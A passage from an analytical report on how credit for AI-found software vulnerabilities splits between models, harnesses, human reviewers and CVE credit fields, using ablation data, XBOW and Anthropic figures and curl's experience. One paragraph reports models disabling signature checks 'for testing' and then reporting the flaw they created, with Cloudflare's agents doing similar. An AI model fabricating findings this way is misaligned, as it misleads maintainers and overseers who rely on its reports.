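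In the table, the engineered prompt narrows one gap between models and widens another. GPT-5.5 found 49.5 more vulnerabilities than GLM-5.1 with the minimal prompt but only 15 more with the engineered prompt, so good instructions partly made up for a weaker model. The engineered prompt widened the gap between GLM-5.1 and Gemma from 17.5 to 50.5, because Gemma could do much less with the instructions. It helped GLM-5.1 find 41 more vulnerabilities on this codebase, but that figure doesn't apply to any of the other three models.

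When GLM-5.1 found those 41, its precision fell from about 87% to 72%, which works out to roughly 24 more false reports per run. The prompt helped GPT-5.5 find only 6.5 more vulnerabilities, but it also raised the model's precision from 90% to 93.5%, a benefit that a comparison of yields alone would miss.

Models may also leave parts of a harness unused. In one variant, the agent could query the call graph instead of receiving it in the prompt. Although both models nominally had the same harness, GPT-5.5 queried the graph in every batch of files, while Gemma queried it in only 3 of its 32 batches in each run.

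The researchers also tried the graph on 21 C and C++ files with known flaws from CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents reproduce real vulnerabilities. It helped all four models, but only by one or two flaws each.

The harness had a much larger effect in another test on CyberGym. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes PAGENT, a harness that uses program analysis to help a model write a proof of concept. DeepSeek 3.1 had been the model in one of the benchmark's weakest agents, but in PAGENT it did at least 53% better than every CyberGym agent in the comparison. The newer DeepSeek 3.2 did at least 132% better in PAGENT, which implies that changing only the model improved the result by about another 50%. These agents were reproducing known vulnerabilities, so the figures don't show how well either model would discover new ones.

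### The value of feedback

A harness also gives an agent feedback on its attempts. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this feedback helps in *SWE-Test*. They ran a fuzzer on 16 real C and C++ programs, selected 60 branches of code that it had eventually reached, and asked agents to write an input that reaches each branch. For Larkpic, the invented picture library, such a task might be to write a file that makes the program run its old-format reader, whether or not that code has a flaw.

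The agents attempted the tasks once with only the source code and once with a checking tool that scored each input they tried. Inputs scored higher the further they followed the fuzzer's route, with a score of 1 for reaching the right function and 2 for taking the target branch. Seven models attempted both versions in Claude Code.

| Model | Without feedback | With feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
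| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 55.0% | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.7% | 41.7% | 15 |
| Kimi-K3 | 25.0% | 35.0% | 10 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.0% | 30.0% | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 35.0% | 27 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 8.3% | 35.0% | 27 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% | 22 |
| Average | 19.3% | 36.4% | 17 |

Feedback helped every model, but it helped Qwen3.8-Max, the best model without it, the least. Kimi-K3 was three times as successful as either DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi-K2.6 without feedback, but both matched it when all three received feedback. An evaluation that always supplied feedback would have rated these three models as equals.

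The checking tool gave more help than anything in a real search, because it had access to a route to the target. A real harness can report crashes and coverage, but not how close an agent is to a flaw that nobody has found. The 17 points therefore probably overstate the value of feedback in an ordinary vulnerability search.

Shi and colleagues also tried some models in Terminus 2, another general-purpose harness, with the same feedback.

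| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% |

GLM-5.2 is the better model under one harness and the worse one under the other, so the ranking depends on the harness. The evidence for this reversal is thin because each agent tried each task once, the lead under Claude Code is four tasks out of 60, and some Terminus 2 runs produced no valid score. The drop from Claude Code to Terminus 2 is much larger than the differences between the two models, and it also appears for the three other models that ran in both harnesses. Giving up early doesn't explain the lower success rate in Terminus 2, at least for Kimi-K2.6. It made a median of 242.5 tool calls in Terminus 2, compared with 68 in its developer's own harness, but succeeded less often (3.7% compared with 16.7%).

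Reasoning effort, which operators can set for some models, belongs to neither the model nor the harness. With feedback, GLM-5.1 reached 25.0% at low effort and 38.3% at high effort. That 13-point rise is about as large as the gain several models got from feedback, and it came from an operator changing one option and paying for more computing.

### Nine planted flaws

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) report the most lopsided result in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. They wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it, each of a different type, along with safe code that looked suspicious. They searched it with LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, a model small enough to run on a laptop.

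The full system found all nine flaws in two phases. In the source phase, it searched the code for dangerous patterns and let the model cite suspicious lines. In the fuzzing phase, it ran the program with AddressSanitizer on hand-written inputs and the model's variations of them. Riegler and colleagues then switched off the hand-written inputs, the pattern matching and a step that corrected the model's labels. Without these, none of the model's own inputs crashed the program, and the model cited lines belonging to two of the flaws.

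The announced scores of "9 of 9" and "0 of 9" use different criteria. The first counts a flaw if either phase found it by any means, while the second counts it only if an input from the model caused a crash. One of the nine flaws is a password written into the source code, which can't cause a crash, so even a perfect model could not have scored nine under the second criterion. The results for each flaw allow a comparison on more similar criteria.

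| Evidence | Full system | Model without the hand-made parts |
|---|---|---|
| Running the program | 7 | 0 |
| Reading the source | 4 | 2 |
| Either | 9 | 2 |

The comparison is still rough. The full system's source count includes pattern matches as well as the model's citations, and one of its seven runtime finds relied on printed output rather than a crash. The gap remains large by any of these measures, but 9 to 2 summarizes it better than 9 to 0.

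Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that they developed the harness over five versions against these same nine flaws, so it would be surprising if it had missed many. An early version scored a false 100% because it read the names of the flaws in comments the researchers had left in the code. The model's own results also vary, and the same configuration may cite none of the flaws in one run and four in another. The researchers therefore treat the difference between the two configurations as their result and don't claim that the system would find every flaw in other software.

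### Sharing out the misses

All these comparisons count what a system found, but a harness can also make a system miss flaws. DeepSec, one of the twelve harnesses that Evron examined for steps that lose real flaws, passes a file to the model only if the file's name matches one of its patterns. The 265 vulnerabilities in Conduit all come from files that DeepSec's scanner selected, and all 24 configurations missed whatever the scanner overlooked.

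Evron doesn't estimate how often harnesses lose a flaw, and he notes that published evaluations of these tools leave it out. The study of Conduit measured the loss at one step, in which 12 of the models rechecked their own findings. They discarded 455 confirmed findings and kept 3,979, a loss of about 10%, counting ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol kept 98% of its confirmed findings, and one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 77%. The harness's builder chose to include the recheck, and the model made the wrong decisions in it, so both contributed to the loss.

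A rule can penalise a model for confidence. Raptor's rule against findings that no other tool supports can remove a correct finding if the model reports it with confidence, but the same finding would reach the report if the model had called it only suspicious.

A log can show where the system lost each missed flaw, but not whether fixing that step would have been enough to find it. Suppose a harness passes on 80 of 100 flawed files and the model recognises the flaw in half of the files it reads. The system finds 40 flaws, and the log shows 20 misses at the harness and 40 at the model. Repairing the harness would recover only 10 flaws, because the model would miss the flaw in half of the 20 added files. Measuring this requires switching off the rule that dropped the files and running the search again with the model. Evron mostly ran the file-selection steps without a model, so his tests show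 where a flaw gets lost but not whether the model would have caught it.

### Dividing nine findings between two contributors

People often want a single percentage from experiments like these. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, is one way to get it. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time, notes how much each adds on joining, and averages over every possible order. With two contributors there are only two orders. If v is the number of flaws found by a given combination, then

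```
model's share   = ½ × [v(model) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(harness)]
harness's share = ½ × [v(harness) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(model)]
```

The two shares always add up to the total gain. In the table at the start of this section, where "neither" means no upgrade, each upgrade gets credit for 24 of the 48 extra flaws.

The rule works well when somebody has measured every combination. The system that searched for planted flaws is an example, provided that its two phases worked independently. The source phase found 4 flaws, the fuzzing phase found 7, and together they found 9, because both phases found two of the same flaws. The source phase's share is ½ × 4 + ½ × (9 − 7) = 3, and the fuzzing phase's share is 6. Crediting each phase only with the flaws that would be missed without it would give the source phase 2 and the fuzzing phase 5, leaving the two flaws that both found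 credited to neither.

Dividing the nine flaws between the model and the hand-made harness is harder because Riegler and colleagues don't report a run of the harness without the model. The full system found 9, and the model alone found 0 on the crash test. If the harness alone would have found x flaws, the model's share is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (9 − x).

| Flaws the harness would find alone | Model's share | Harness's share |
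|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |

So the published counts of 9 and 0 are compatible with giving the model half the credit or none. The breakdown by flaw suggests none. Pattern matching and hand-written inputs account for seven of the finds, and the only flaw credited to the model is the hard-coded password, which the harness's own search also found. It is therefore quite plausible that the harness deserves the credit, but the evidence for this is the breakdown, not the difference between 9 and 0. A run with the model switched off would have settled the question, and the full system takes only about four minutes to run on a laptop.

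Counting the two cited lines as the model's own result would add 1 to its share in each row, so the choice of criterion matters, as does the missing run.

### When neither part works alone

Most of the harnesses in the previous section depend on a model far more than this one does. Claude Code, for example, does nothing without a model. If the harness alone finds nothing, the Shapley formula gives the model at least half the credit for every result, even when the harness is brilliant and the model is mediocre. This minimum follows from the formula rather than from any experiment.

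Suppose neither the model nor the harness can find Larkpic's caption flaw alone, because the model can't run the library and the harness can't form a hypothesis. Removing either one loses the whole finding, so in one sense each is responsible for 100% of it. The Shapley value splits the credit equally because it gives equal shares to contributors that add the same amount. This convention is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't require it. One could also divide the credit by money spent or hours worked, or give most of it to the part that would be hardest to replace, and further runs of the system wouldn't show that any of these divisions is wrong.

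The shares also depend on the list of contributors. If the list has only the model and the harness, and both are necessary, the model gets half. If it splits the harness into the build, the file ranking and the crash detector, all of them necessary, the model gets a quarter. Adding the operator who chose Larkpic reduces that to a fifth, though the search and the flaw haven't changed. Whoever writes the list can make the model's share almost as small as they like, so a percentage such as "the AI did 25% of the work" means little without the list.

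Ablations are still useful for questions other than how to divide credit. They show what someone without a particular part of the system can expect to achieve, which matters for judging what a model enables a beginner to do. They also help a team decide what to improve next. On Conduit, better instructions would have helped a team using GLM-5.1 with the minimal prompt find 41 more vulnerabilities per run. A team already using GPT-5.5 would have found 6.5 more, which is less than the difference between two runs with the same prompt.

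The result with the least help is the relevant one for unassisted capability, but even this depends on what the experimenter provided. The minimal prompt on Conduit still came with DeepSec's selection of files and an agent program. A one-line instruction may also make a model do much worse than it could. GLM-5.1 more than doubled its yield when its instructions improved. A low score in the barest configuration is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, and a different prompt might raise the score even without adding security expertise.

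## Human checking between the system's output and the published finding

GLM-5.1's false reports on Conduit went only to the researchers who were counting them. In an ordinary search, someone has to decide which of a system's findings to send to the software's maintainer. When a company announces high precision, much of it may be due to the people who made that decision.

A candidate can go through four kinds of check. The table applies each to the caption overflow in Larkpic, the invented picture library.

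| Check | On Larkpic | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic proof | AddressSanitizer stops the program when it opens the malicious picture | Whether the flaw matters to anyone |
| Review by a second model | Another model reads the report and tries to refute it | Whether both models made the same mistake |
| Review by the operator's staff | A person repeats the overflow on an ordinary copy of Larkpic and decides whether to report it | Whether the maintainer will agree |
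| Judgement by the maintainer | Larkpic's maintainer accepts the report, rejects it or marks it as a duplicate | How many candidates the finder threw away first |

A crash is good proof of a memory error, but many website flaws don't cause a crash, so somebody has to build another test. XBOW, which sells an agent that attacks web applications, calls its tests validators. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another person's browser, the validator opens the page in an automated browser and checks whether the script ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, the professor who leads this work, told an audience that he had given them "good reasons not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability", according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. But XBOW's validators sometimes use a language model, so a second model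 still makes some of the decisions.

Maintainers can answer questions that the other checks leave open. VulnCheck lists several, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty component, whether somebody has already reported the flaw, and whether the flaw lies outside what the project promises to protect. Staff at a security company can guess the answers but will sometimes be wrong.

### 500 candidates, 50 of them real

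Suppose a company's agent searches a set of libraries and produces 500 candidate vulnerabilities, of which 50 are real. The company's staff examine all of them before reporting any. They recognise 45 of the 50 real flaws and mistake 5 of the 450 false ones for real.

| | Real | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the agent | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 45 | 5 | 90% |

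The company can truthfully announce that maintainers confirmed 90% of the vulnerabilities its AI reported. If a person spends two hours on average checking each of the 500 candidates, the review takes 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work. That is about 22 hours for each real flaw reported. At half an hour per candidate, it would still take 250 hours. The staff also discarded five real flaws, which don't appear in the published figures.

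It is easier to see how much the staff contributed by using odds, the ratio of real findings to false ones:

```
odds after review = odds before review × (share of real ones kept / share of false ones kept)
```

The odds that a finding is real start at 1 to 9 here and end at 9 to 1, so the review improved them by a factor of 81. If the agent's own precision had been 60%, the odds would have started at 3 to 2, and the staff would have needed only a sixfold improvement to reach the same 90%. Two companies can therefore announce the same precision even if one has a far better agent and the other relies far more on its staff to filter out false findings.

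An automatic check before human review can reduce the staff's work. If a crash detector had rejected 400 of the false candidates and none of the real ones, people would have needed 200 hours to read the remaining 100. More of the credit for the sorting would then go to whoever built the detector.

If the company skips the review, maintainers receive 500 reports and have to sort them themselves. The maintainers of curl, the file-transfer tool, were in roughly this position in 2025, when about 5% of the reports they received were valid, according to records that Lbath and colleagues collected.

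### A researcher who judged every candidate by hand

The invented 10% is not unusually low. In *Testing AI for Vulnerability Research*, xclow3n describes spending about a week and a half using AI models to search for vulnerabilities, including in several libraries for SAML, a standard that lets people use one account to log in to many websites. The researcher, who was new to using AI for this work, first assembled notes on known SAML flaws and attack techniques, then had a leading model check the libraries against them.

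In a mature, well-examined library, the model reported 18 findings, each with high confidence and a convincing explanation, but only one was worth reporting. It was a filter that decided whether a name belonged to evil.com by looking only at how the name ended, so notevil.com also matched. Of the other 17, seven were design choices the maintainers had documented, four were the maintainers' intentional departures from the standard, three were in code that could never run, two were theoretical, and one was cosmetic.

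The same method produced 14 confirmed vulnerabilities in 20 minutes in a library that had received much less security review. Two let an attacker bypass the login completely. The researcher, not the maintainers, confirmed the findings, but the contrast with the first library is large. With the same model and notes, the results depended almost entirely on the person's sorting in the first library and much less on it in the second. A precision figure for "the model" would need to include the kind of library it came from.

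Automatic proof that a bug exists would not have replaced this researcher's work. In an earlier experiment, the models found 200 oddities in 12 programs that read XML, a common text format for structured data. Of these, 53 were confirmed as bugs, which a test can demonstrate. The researcher then checked major programs that depend on such software, found none that an attacker could harm this way, and reported nothing.

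The researcher also had to check the proofs. A model would sometimes turn off signature checking "for testing", or choose an insecure setting, and then report the flaw it had created. Cloudflare's agents did something similar when editing source code, so Cloudflare wrote a rule to catch it. Without such a rule, a person had to confirm that each flaw existed in the real library with its real settings.

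### XBOW's 1,060 reports

In 2025, XBOW entered its agent in programmes on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward. The agent reached first place in the US ranking. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* explains that the company had hundreds of thousands of possible targets, so it built a scoring system to pick promising ones by signs such as login forms and the technologies in use. Language models and staff together turned the programmes' rules into usable data. The agent then searched for flaws, and the validators tested what it found.

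XBOW calls all the findings "fully automated", but its security team reviewed them before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports but doesn't say how many findings the team held back.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted as genuine but not fixed | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative, usually meaning that no action was needed | 209 |
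| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

The first five rows add up to 886, the number of closed reports in the preprint. Lbath and colleagues give 72% of these as genuine, which is correct only if the 208 duplicates are included (130 + 303 + 208 = 641). Counting duplicates is a fair way to judge the agent, since they are usually real flaws, but it is less suitable for judging how much the campaign added. Only 433 of the 886 (49%) were both genuine and new, and only 130 of all the reports (12%) had led to a fix.

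XBOW also claims that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue. Its table of outcomes contradicts this, since it lists 245 reports as informative or not applicable. XBOW says that many of the informative reports went to programmes that exclude certain kinds of flaw, and that its staff closed most of the 36 not-applicable ones.

How far the staff review inflated the 72% depends on how many reports the staff discarded, which XBOW has not published. The agent's own precision would fall below half only if the staff had discarded more than 396 false reports in addition to the 886 they sent, or almost one for every two sent. If the staff mostly read and approved what the validators had passed, the agent's own rate is close to 72%. Either is possible, and XBOW could settle the question by publishing the count.

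### Who chose the 1,752 Mythos findings

Anthropic reported that reviewers rejected 165 of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings behind the 90.6% figure. The reviewers reproduced each issue, reassessed its severity, looked for an existing fix and wrote the report to the maintainer. Six outside firms did nearly all of this work. They are independent in that they didn't build the model, but Anthropic engaged them.

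How findings were chosen for review is less clear than how they were assessed. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model produced 23,019 findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The reviewers assessed 1,752 findings, all from that group, so the model's own severity ratings were the first filter. Those 1,752 were 28% of the group, but Anthropic doesn't explain how anyone chose them.

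Of the 1,752 findings in the sample, 62.4% had kept a high or critical rating. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 such flaws. The estimate is sound if the sample resembled the rest, but too high if reviewers started with the clearest cases and too low if they started with the hardest.

By 2 November 2026, the count on Anthropic's public dashboard had grown to 37,966 candidates and now included findings of every severity and from other Claude models. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2% of those reviewed. The precision of the whole set depends on the other 31,590, which no firm had reviewed.

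| Share of unreviewed candidates that are real | Precision of all 37,966 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 94.2%, the same as the reviewed ones | 94% |
| 100% | 99% |

Neither the first row nor the last is credible, but a reader who doesn't know how the firms' share was chosen can do little better than guess between the middle two. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before any sorting, so the unreviewed candidates could well be of lower quality than those the firms saw. The definition of a "true positive" includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer won't fix. Anthropic calls the number of true positives only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to appear.

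Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. The dashboard now partly addresses this objection with a ledger of cryptographic fingerprints, one for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Once Anthropic releases the details of a finding, anyone can check them against its fingerprint. But the ledger had 7,349 entries in November, so it doesn't cover the other 30,000 or so candidates.

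Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without the firms' check, in some cases at the maintainers' request, and it warns that some may be false. In November it also lowered some of its totals after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its other findings. Even a careful reviewer can miss a duplicate when a colleague has reviewed the same flaw in a different form.

### Reports that led to a fix

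Fixes offer a second test of the same programmes. Lbath and colleagues counted them.

| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Big Sleep's reports are classed as curated and the other three groups as bulk reports. Big Sleep's 94% success rate is what one would expect if someone had sorted the findings carefully first, and it is almost the same as the 93% for reports that Project Zero's human researchers sent between 2019 and 2021. But the count starts with the 87 reports that went out, so it doesn't show how many candidates Google dropped or how much of the sorting people did. A programme's success rate therefore reveals less about its agent as curation increases.

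The gap between Anthropic's two rows may partly reflect the firms' review. Lbath and colleagues warn against attributing such differences to the way reports are sent, because the programmes also differ in their targets and the severity and age of their reports. A maintainer is also more likely to fix every report when there are two than when there are two hundred.

### Five findings in curl

A maintainer may reject findings that someone else has already approved, as happened with curl. Daniel Stenberg, curl's creator, had accepted an offer to have the model search curl, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. All five findings were labelled "confirmed", but Stenberg's team accepted only one as a vulnerability, of low severity, and another was "just a bug". Stenberg announced the result on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*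 (2026).

Fort quotes Stenberg as saying he saw no evidence that this set-up found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Fort's company, AISLE, makes one of those tools and competes with Anthropic, but Stenberg's verdicts on the findings don't depend on Fort.

Five findings are still enough to show that curl was not a typical case. If each finding had a 90.6% chance of being valid, the chance that at most one of the five would be valid is about 1 in 2,800. Even if the ordinary bug counts as valid, the chance of two or fewer valid findings is about 1 in 140.

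There are two better explanations. The first is that the target was different. Experts and tools have searched curl so thoroughly that few real flaws remain, but the code can still look suspicious in as many places as before, as in xclow3n's mature SAML library. The second is that the judges were different. A firm that reproduces a problem may call it a vulnerability, while the maintainer knows that the documentation permits the behaviour. Anthropic concedes that its firms may sometimes have misjudged a finding, and that it learns only from maintainers whether they intend to fix one. To separate the two explanations, the firms and the maintainers would have to judge the same findings without seeing each other's verdicts.

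### When a check afterwards changes the grade

On the A0 to A5 autonomy scale, a human check after the run does not lower the level, because Lbath and colleagues use it to measure correctness. This reasoning holds when the check only measures the agent's output. For example, a security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial agent. A stricter check would have changed the percentage but not the work the agent did.

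The staff in the invented company, by contrast, reviewed the agent's candidates before maintainers saw them. If the company had sent all 500 candidates to maintainers, the precision would have been 10%, which is category C0, and the autonomy level would not have counted. After a thousand hours of human review, maintainers saw a precision of 90%, which is C2, so the agent would get A4 at expert precision, nearly the best grade. The agent and its output were the same in both cases, so the difference in grade came from the human work.

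One could defend the rule by appealing to the definition of correctness, which is the share of a system's results that the party receiving them finds correct. The company's own staff received the agent's results first, so on that reading the precision is 10% and the rule gives the right answer. This seems to me the best reading, but a grader can apply it only if the company publishes what its staff rejected. Anthropic's firms also decided which findings reached maintainers, but this did not distort the 90.6% figure because the total still includes the 165 rejected findings. XBOW published the programme owners' verdicts but not its own team's, so the grader has only the later figure.

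Human checking also complicates the rating for validation, the task of confirming or rejecting candidates, because staff who reject false candidates are doing part of that task. XBOW's June 2025 result is still rated A4 for both discovery and validation. That rating is fair if the system's validators had already removed nearly all the false candidates and staff changed little, but generous if staff changed a lot. The scale has no level for a person who filters the output, since A3 covers people who prepare the target or help an agent that gets stuck.

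The rule has little effect on the timeline, since leaving out XBOW's reports only moves the first A4 result from June to August 2025. Keeping only results with details that outsiders can check has the same effect, because the June result rests on XBOW's own account. The rule matters more for comparing companies, since those with the most staff to spare can gain the most from it.

Lbath and colleagues ask people who use these systems to publish how many targets and reports each result comes from. To apportion credit, they would also need to publish how many candidates their staff discarded and how many hours this took. The invented company's entry would then read "500 candidates, 450 discarded by staff, 50 reported, 45 accepted, 1,000 hours". A reader could work out that the agent was right about one time in ten and that staff filtered out nearly all the other candidates.

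## Who is named in CVE records and advisories

A CVE record can include a list of credits, but it has no standard place for counts of discarded candidates or hours of review. The CVE Program's *CVE JSON record format*, which records must follow, describes credits as statements acknowledging people, organisations or tools for work related to the flaw. Each credit has a free-text name and can have one of ten roles. The table applies these roles to the caption overflow in Larkpic, the invented picture library, assuming that an operator typed the library's name and a system found the flaw overnight.

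| Role | What the holder does | On Larkpic |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Identifies the vulnerability | The system, the operator or the operator's employer |
| Reporter | Notifies the supplier or the issuer of the record | The operator |
| Analyst | Validates the vulnerability or its severity | The colleague who repeated the overflow |
| Coordinator | Helps to organise the response | A go-between, if there was one |
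| Remediation developer, reviewer or verifier | Writes, reviews or tests the fix | The maintainer and any helpers |
| Tool | Helps somebody discover the flaw | The model, the harness or AddressSanitizer |
| Sponsor | Supports the work | The company that paid for the computing |
| Other | No definition | Anyone else |

The system fits two of these roles. It is a finder because it identified the flaw, and a tool because the operator used it to discover the flaw. The format has no rule for choosing between them. In version 5.0 the default role is finder, so software that applies the default will treat a name entered without a role as the finder's.

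### Similar work under different credit lines

On 26 March 2026, FreeBSD (2026) published an advisory for the overflow in its network file-sharing server, the flaw AISLE later used to test small models. The advisory credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". The CVE record, reproduced in *CVE-2026-4747* (2026) in the public database GCVE, lists that whole phrase as a single entry with the role "finder", so a program that counted only entries with the role "tool" would miss Claude.

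The phrase doesn't identify the model either. In a thread on FreeBSD's user forum, *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*, one user asked whether the same credit line on two later fixes meant the public Claude or Mythos Preview. Another replied that Carlini doesn't usually specify the version. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found the March flaw, but the company had not announced the model when FreeBSD published the advisory.

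Anthropic's own page on the flaw, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, has separate fields for severity ratings from Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer. Claude and the maintainer both rated the flaw high, and the firm's rating is blank. The credit line does not include these ratings.

Other projects and companies describe similar work differently. For the SQLite flaw that Google found with a tip about attackers, the record credits an analyst "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". That wording suggests a helper, whereas "using" suggests an instrument, but neither phrase shows how much the agent did. According to Fort, the advisories for three other FreeBSD flaws name only his company, AISLE, as the reporter. In the Linux kernel, the "Reported-by" line of a fix may name the robot syzbot and no person.

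None of the ten roles covers the person who chose the target or built the harness. An issuer could list both as "other" or describe their work in up to 4,096 characters of free text, but software that compares thousands of records would have trouble finding such descriptions. The analyst role can show that somebody checked the flaw, but not how many false candidates that person rejected. Rejected candidates never receive a record, so precision has to be published elsewhere.

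Anyone can propose adding a role to the format, according to the CVE Project's *CVE Record Format*. A working group decides how to proceed by consensus, and the CVE Board has the final say. A role for the harness's builder would be easy to define, but it would help only if issuers filled in the field.

### Records that name nobody

Many issuers leave the credits empty, which the format allows. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, examined all 4,889 CVE records published in a two-week window and found credits in 2,294 (46.9%). Whether a record had credits depended mostly on the issuer's practice.

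| Issuer | Records | Records with credits |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 570 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 438 | 0 |
| Linux kernel | 416 | 0 |
| MITRE | 86 | 0 |
| Red Hat | 143 | 82 |
| Apache | 96 | 60 |
| VulnCheck | 473 | 434 |
| VulDB | 291 | 290 |
| WPScan | 342 | 342 |

The first four issuers account for 58% of the records without credits. The names missing from GitHub's records are often public. Syed found 238 GitHub CVE records that omit credits given in their public advisories. For example, the advisory for CVE-2023-22460 credits a user called hacdias as analyst. Somebody reported the missing credits to GitHub in January 2023. GitHub replied that including credits would have doubled or tripled the work on that project, and the issue was still open in August 2026.

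The role listed in a GitHub advisory may reflect how a person submitted information. According to GitHub's *Security advisories now have multiple types of credits* (2023), a credited person who submitted a private vulnerability report automatically becomes a "reporter", and one who submitted an edit to the advisory database becomes an "analyst". Someone who pastes a model's output into a private report therefore gets the same role as someone who spent a month reading the code.

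Credits can also disappear after an issuer has entered them. Syed checked 43 CVE records with credits against their copies in the US National Vulnerability Database, which republishes CVE records with further analysis. None of the copies kept the credits, because the database's format has no field for them.

Syed posted these figures to a mailing list, and nobody has formally reviewed them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, agreed in a reply that most issuers leave the field empty, partly because trying to fill it in leads to squabbling. He ended the exchange in a second reply, having concluded that he was "talking to a bot". Whoever wrote the messages also released the scripts and raw data, so others can check the count, which is close to the 43% that Lbath and colleagues found for all records from 2026.

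### From 268 records to 2,290

Lbath and colleagues also counted the records that name an AI system as finder. They found 268 in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, when such records made up 2.4% to 2.8% of all records each quarter. These records came from a few dozen organisations per quarter. The count includes flaws on lists that laboratories and suppliers publish themselves, to compensate for some of the missing credits.

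Lbath and colleagues call the count a lower bound because most records name no tool. But the count also includes records that name only a system's operator, so a record that credits AISLE counts even if an employee found the flaw by reading the code. If such cases are rare, the count is still a lower bound on the number of flaws AI helped find. It is not a lower bound on the number AI found with little human help, since "using Claude" could mean an unattended search or a single question about one function.

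Issuers published 89,749 CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, up 50,111 from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Even if all 2,290 records that credit AI were additional, they would account for less than 5% of the increase. Either AI is responsible for little of the increase, or most records of flaws it helped find don't credit it. The share of all records that involve AI is the credited share, about 2.6%, divided by the fraction of AI-assisted finds whose records credit AI.

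| AI-assisted finds that name the AI | Implied share of all 2026 records |
|---|---|
| All | 2.6% |
| Half | 5% |
| One in ten | 26% |
| One in twenty | 51% |

Nobody has measured that fraction, but there are reasons to think it is low. Six issuers account for two thirds of the increase, and three of them (GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel) entered no credits in Syed's sample. Records that suppliers and projects issue for their own software rose 2.8 times, compared with 1.6 times for third-party issuers such as researchers and bounty programmes. A supplier that uses a model to find a flaw in its own code has no outside finder to credit. Records therefore increased most among the issuers least likely to credit a finder, though this could have other causes, such as suppliers publishing records for flaws they used to fix quietly.

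### Why so many credited finders are new

Of the 2026 records, 43% name a finder, and 70% of the credits in those records went to finders who had never been credited before. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it reached 51%. The number of distinct finders rose from 3,987 to 10,326. Lbath and colleagues think this suggests that finding vulnerabilities has become accessible to people without an established record.

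The 70% can't be the share of credits that were a finder's first. About 38,600 of the 2026 records name a finder, so 10,326 finders could have had a first credit in at most 27% of them. If the figure is the share of all credits that went to newcomers, as the preprint words it, newcomers received at least 2.6 credits each on average. A few very productive newcomers could then account for much of the 70%, and a company whose agent began reporting flaws in 2026 would count as one newcomer with perhaps hundreds of credits. That would still be an effect of AI, but it would be weak evidence about beginners.

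Some explanations don't involve AI. Because names are free text, the same person can look like several finders. CIRCL's *Vulnerability Credits*, a public list of credited names, has five entries for Chizuru Toyama, a researcher at Trend Micro and TXOne Networks, and two of them differ only by a full stop. Lbath and colleagues define a finder as an identity named in a credit and don't explain how they matched different spellings. Inconsistent spelling is an old problem, so it can explain a high share of newcomers more easily than it can explain a jump from 51% to 70%. But new wording that names an AI could contribute to the jump. If Carlini already had a credit under his own name, a simple comparison would treat "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" as a new finder.

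The mix of issuers also affects who counts as a "first-time finder". VulnCheck, which credits somebody in 92% of its records in Syed's sample, is one of the six issuers behind most of the growth. A researcher who had reported flaws through GitHub or Microsoft for ten years might never have appeared in a CVE credit, and would then count as a first-time finder after their first report through VulnCheck. If an issuer starts filling in the credit field, all of its regular reporters look new at once.

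An analyst could separate these explanations by merging different spellings of the same name, keeping only issuers that filled in credits throughout, and counting people instead of credits. If the share of newcomers still jumped in 2026, the case for easier access would be much stronger. Even then, the credits wouldn't show whether the new finders were beginners or experienced developers who had never looked for security flaws before.

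### What projects ask reporters to disclose

Some projects now have rules that depend on whether a reporter used AI. According to Lbath and colleagues, under the Linux kernel's documentation on security bugs, people should treat a bug found with a language model as public, without the usual private period for a fix.

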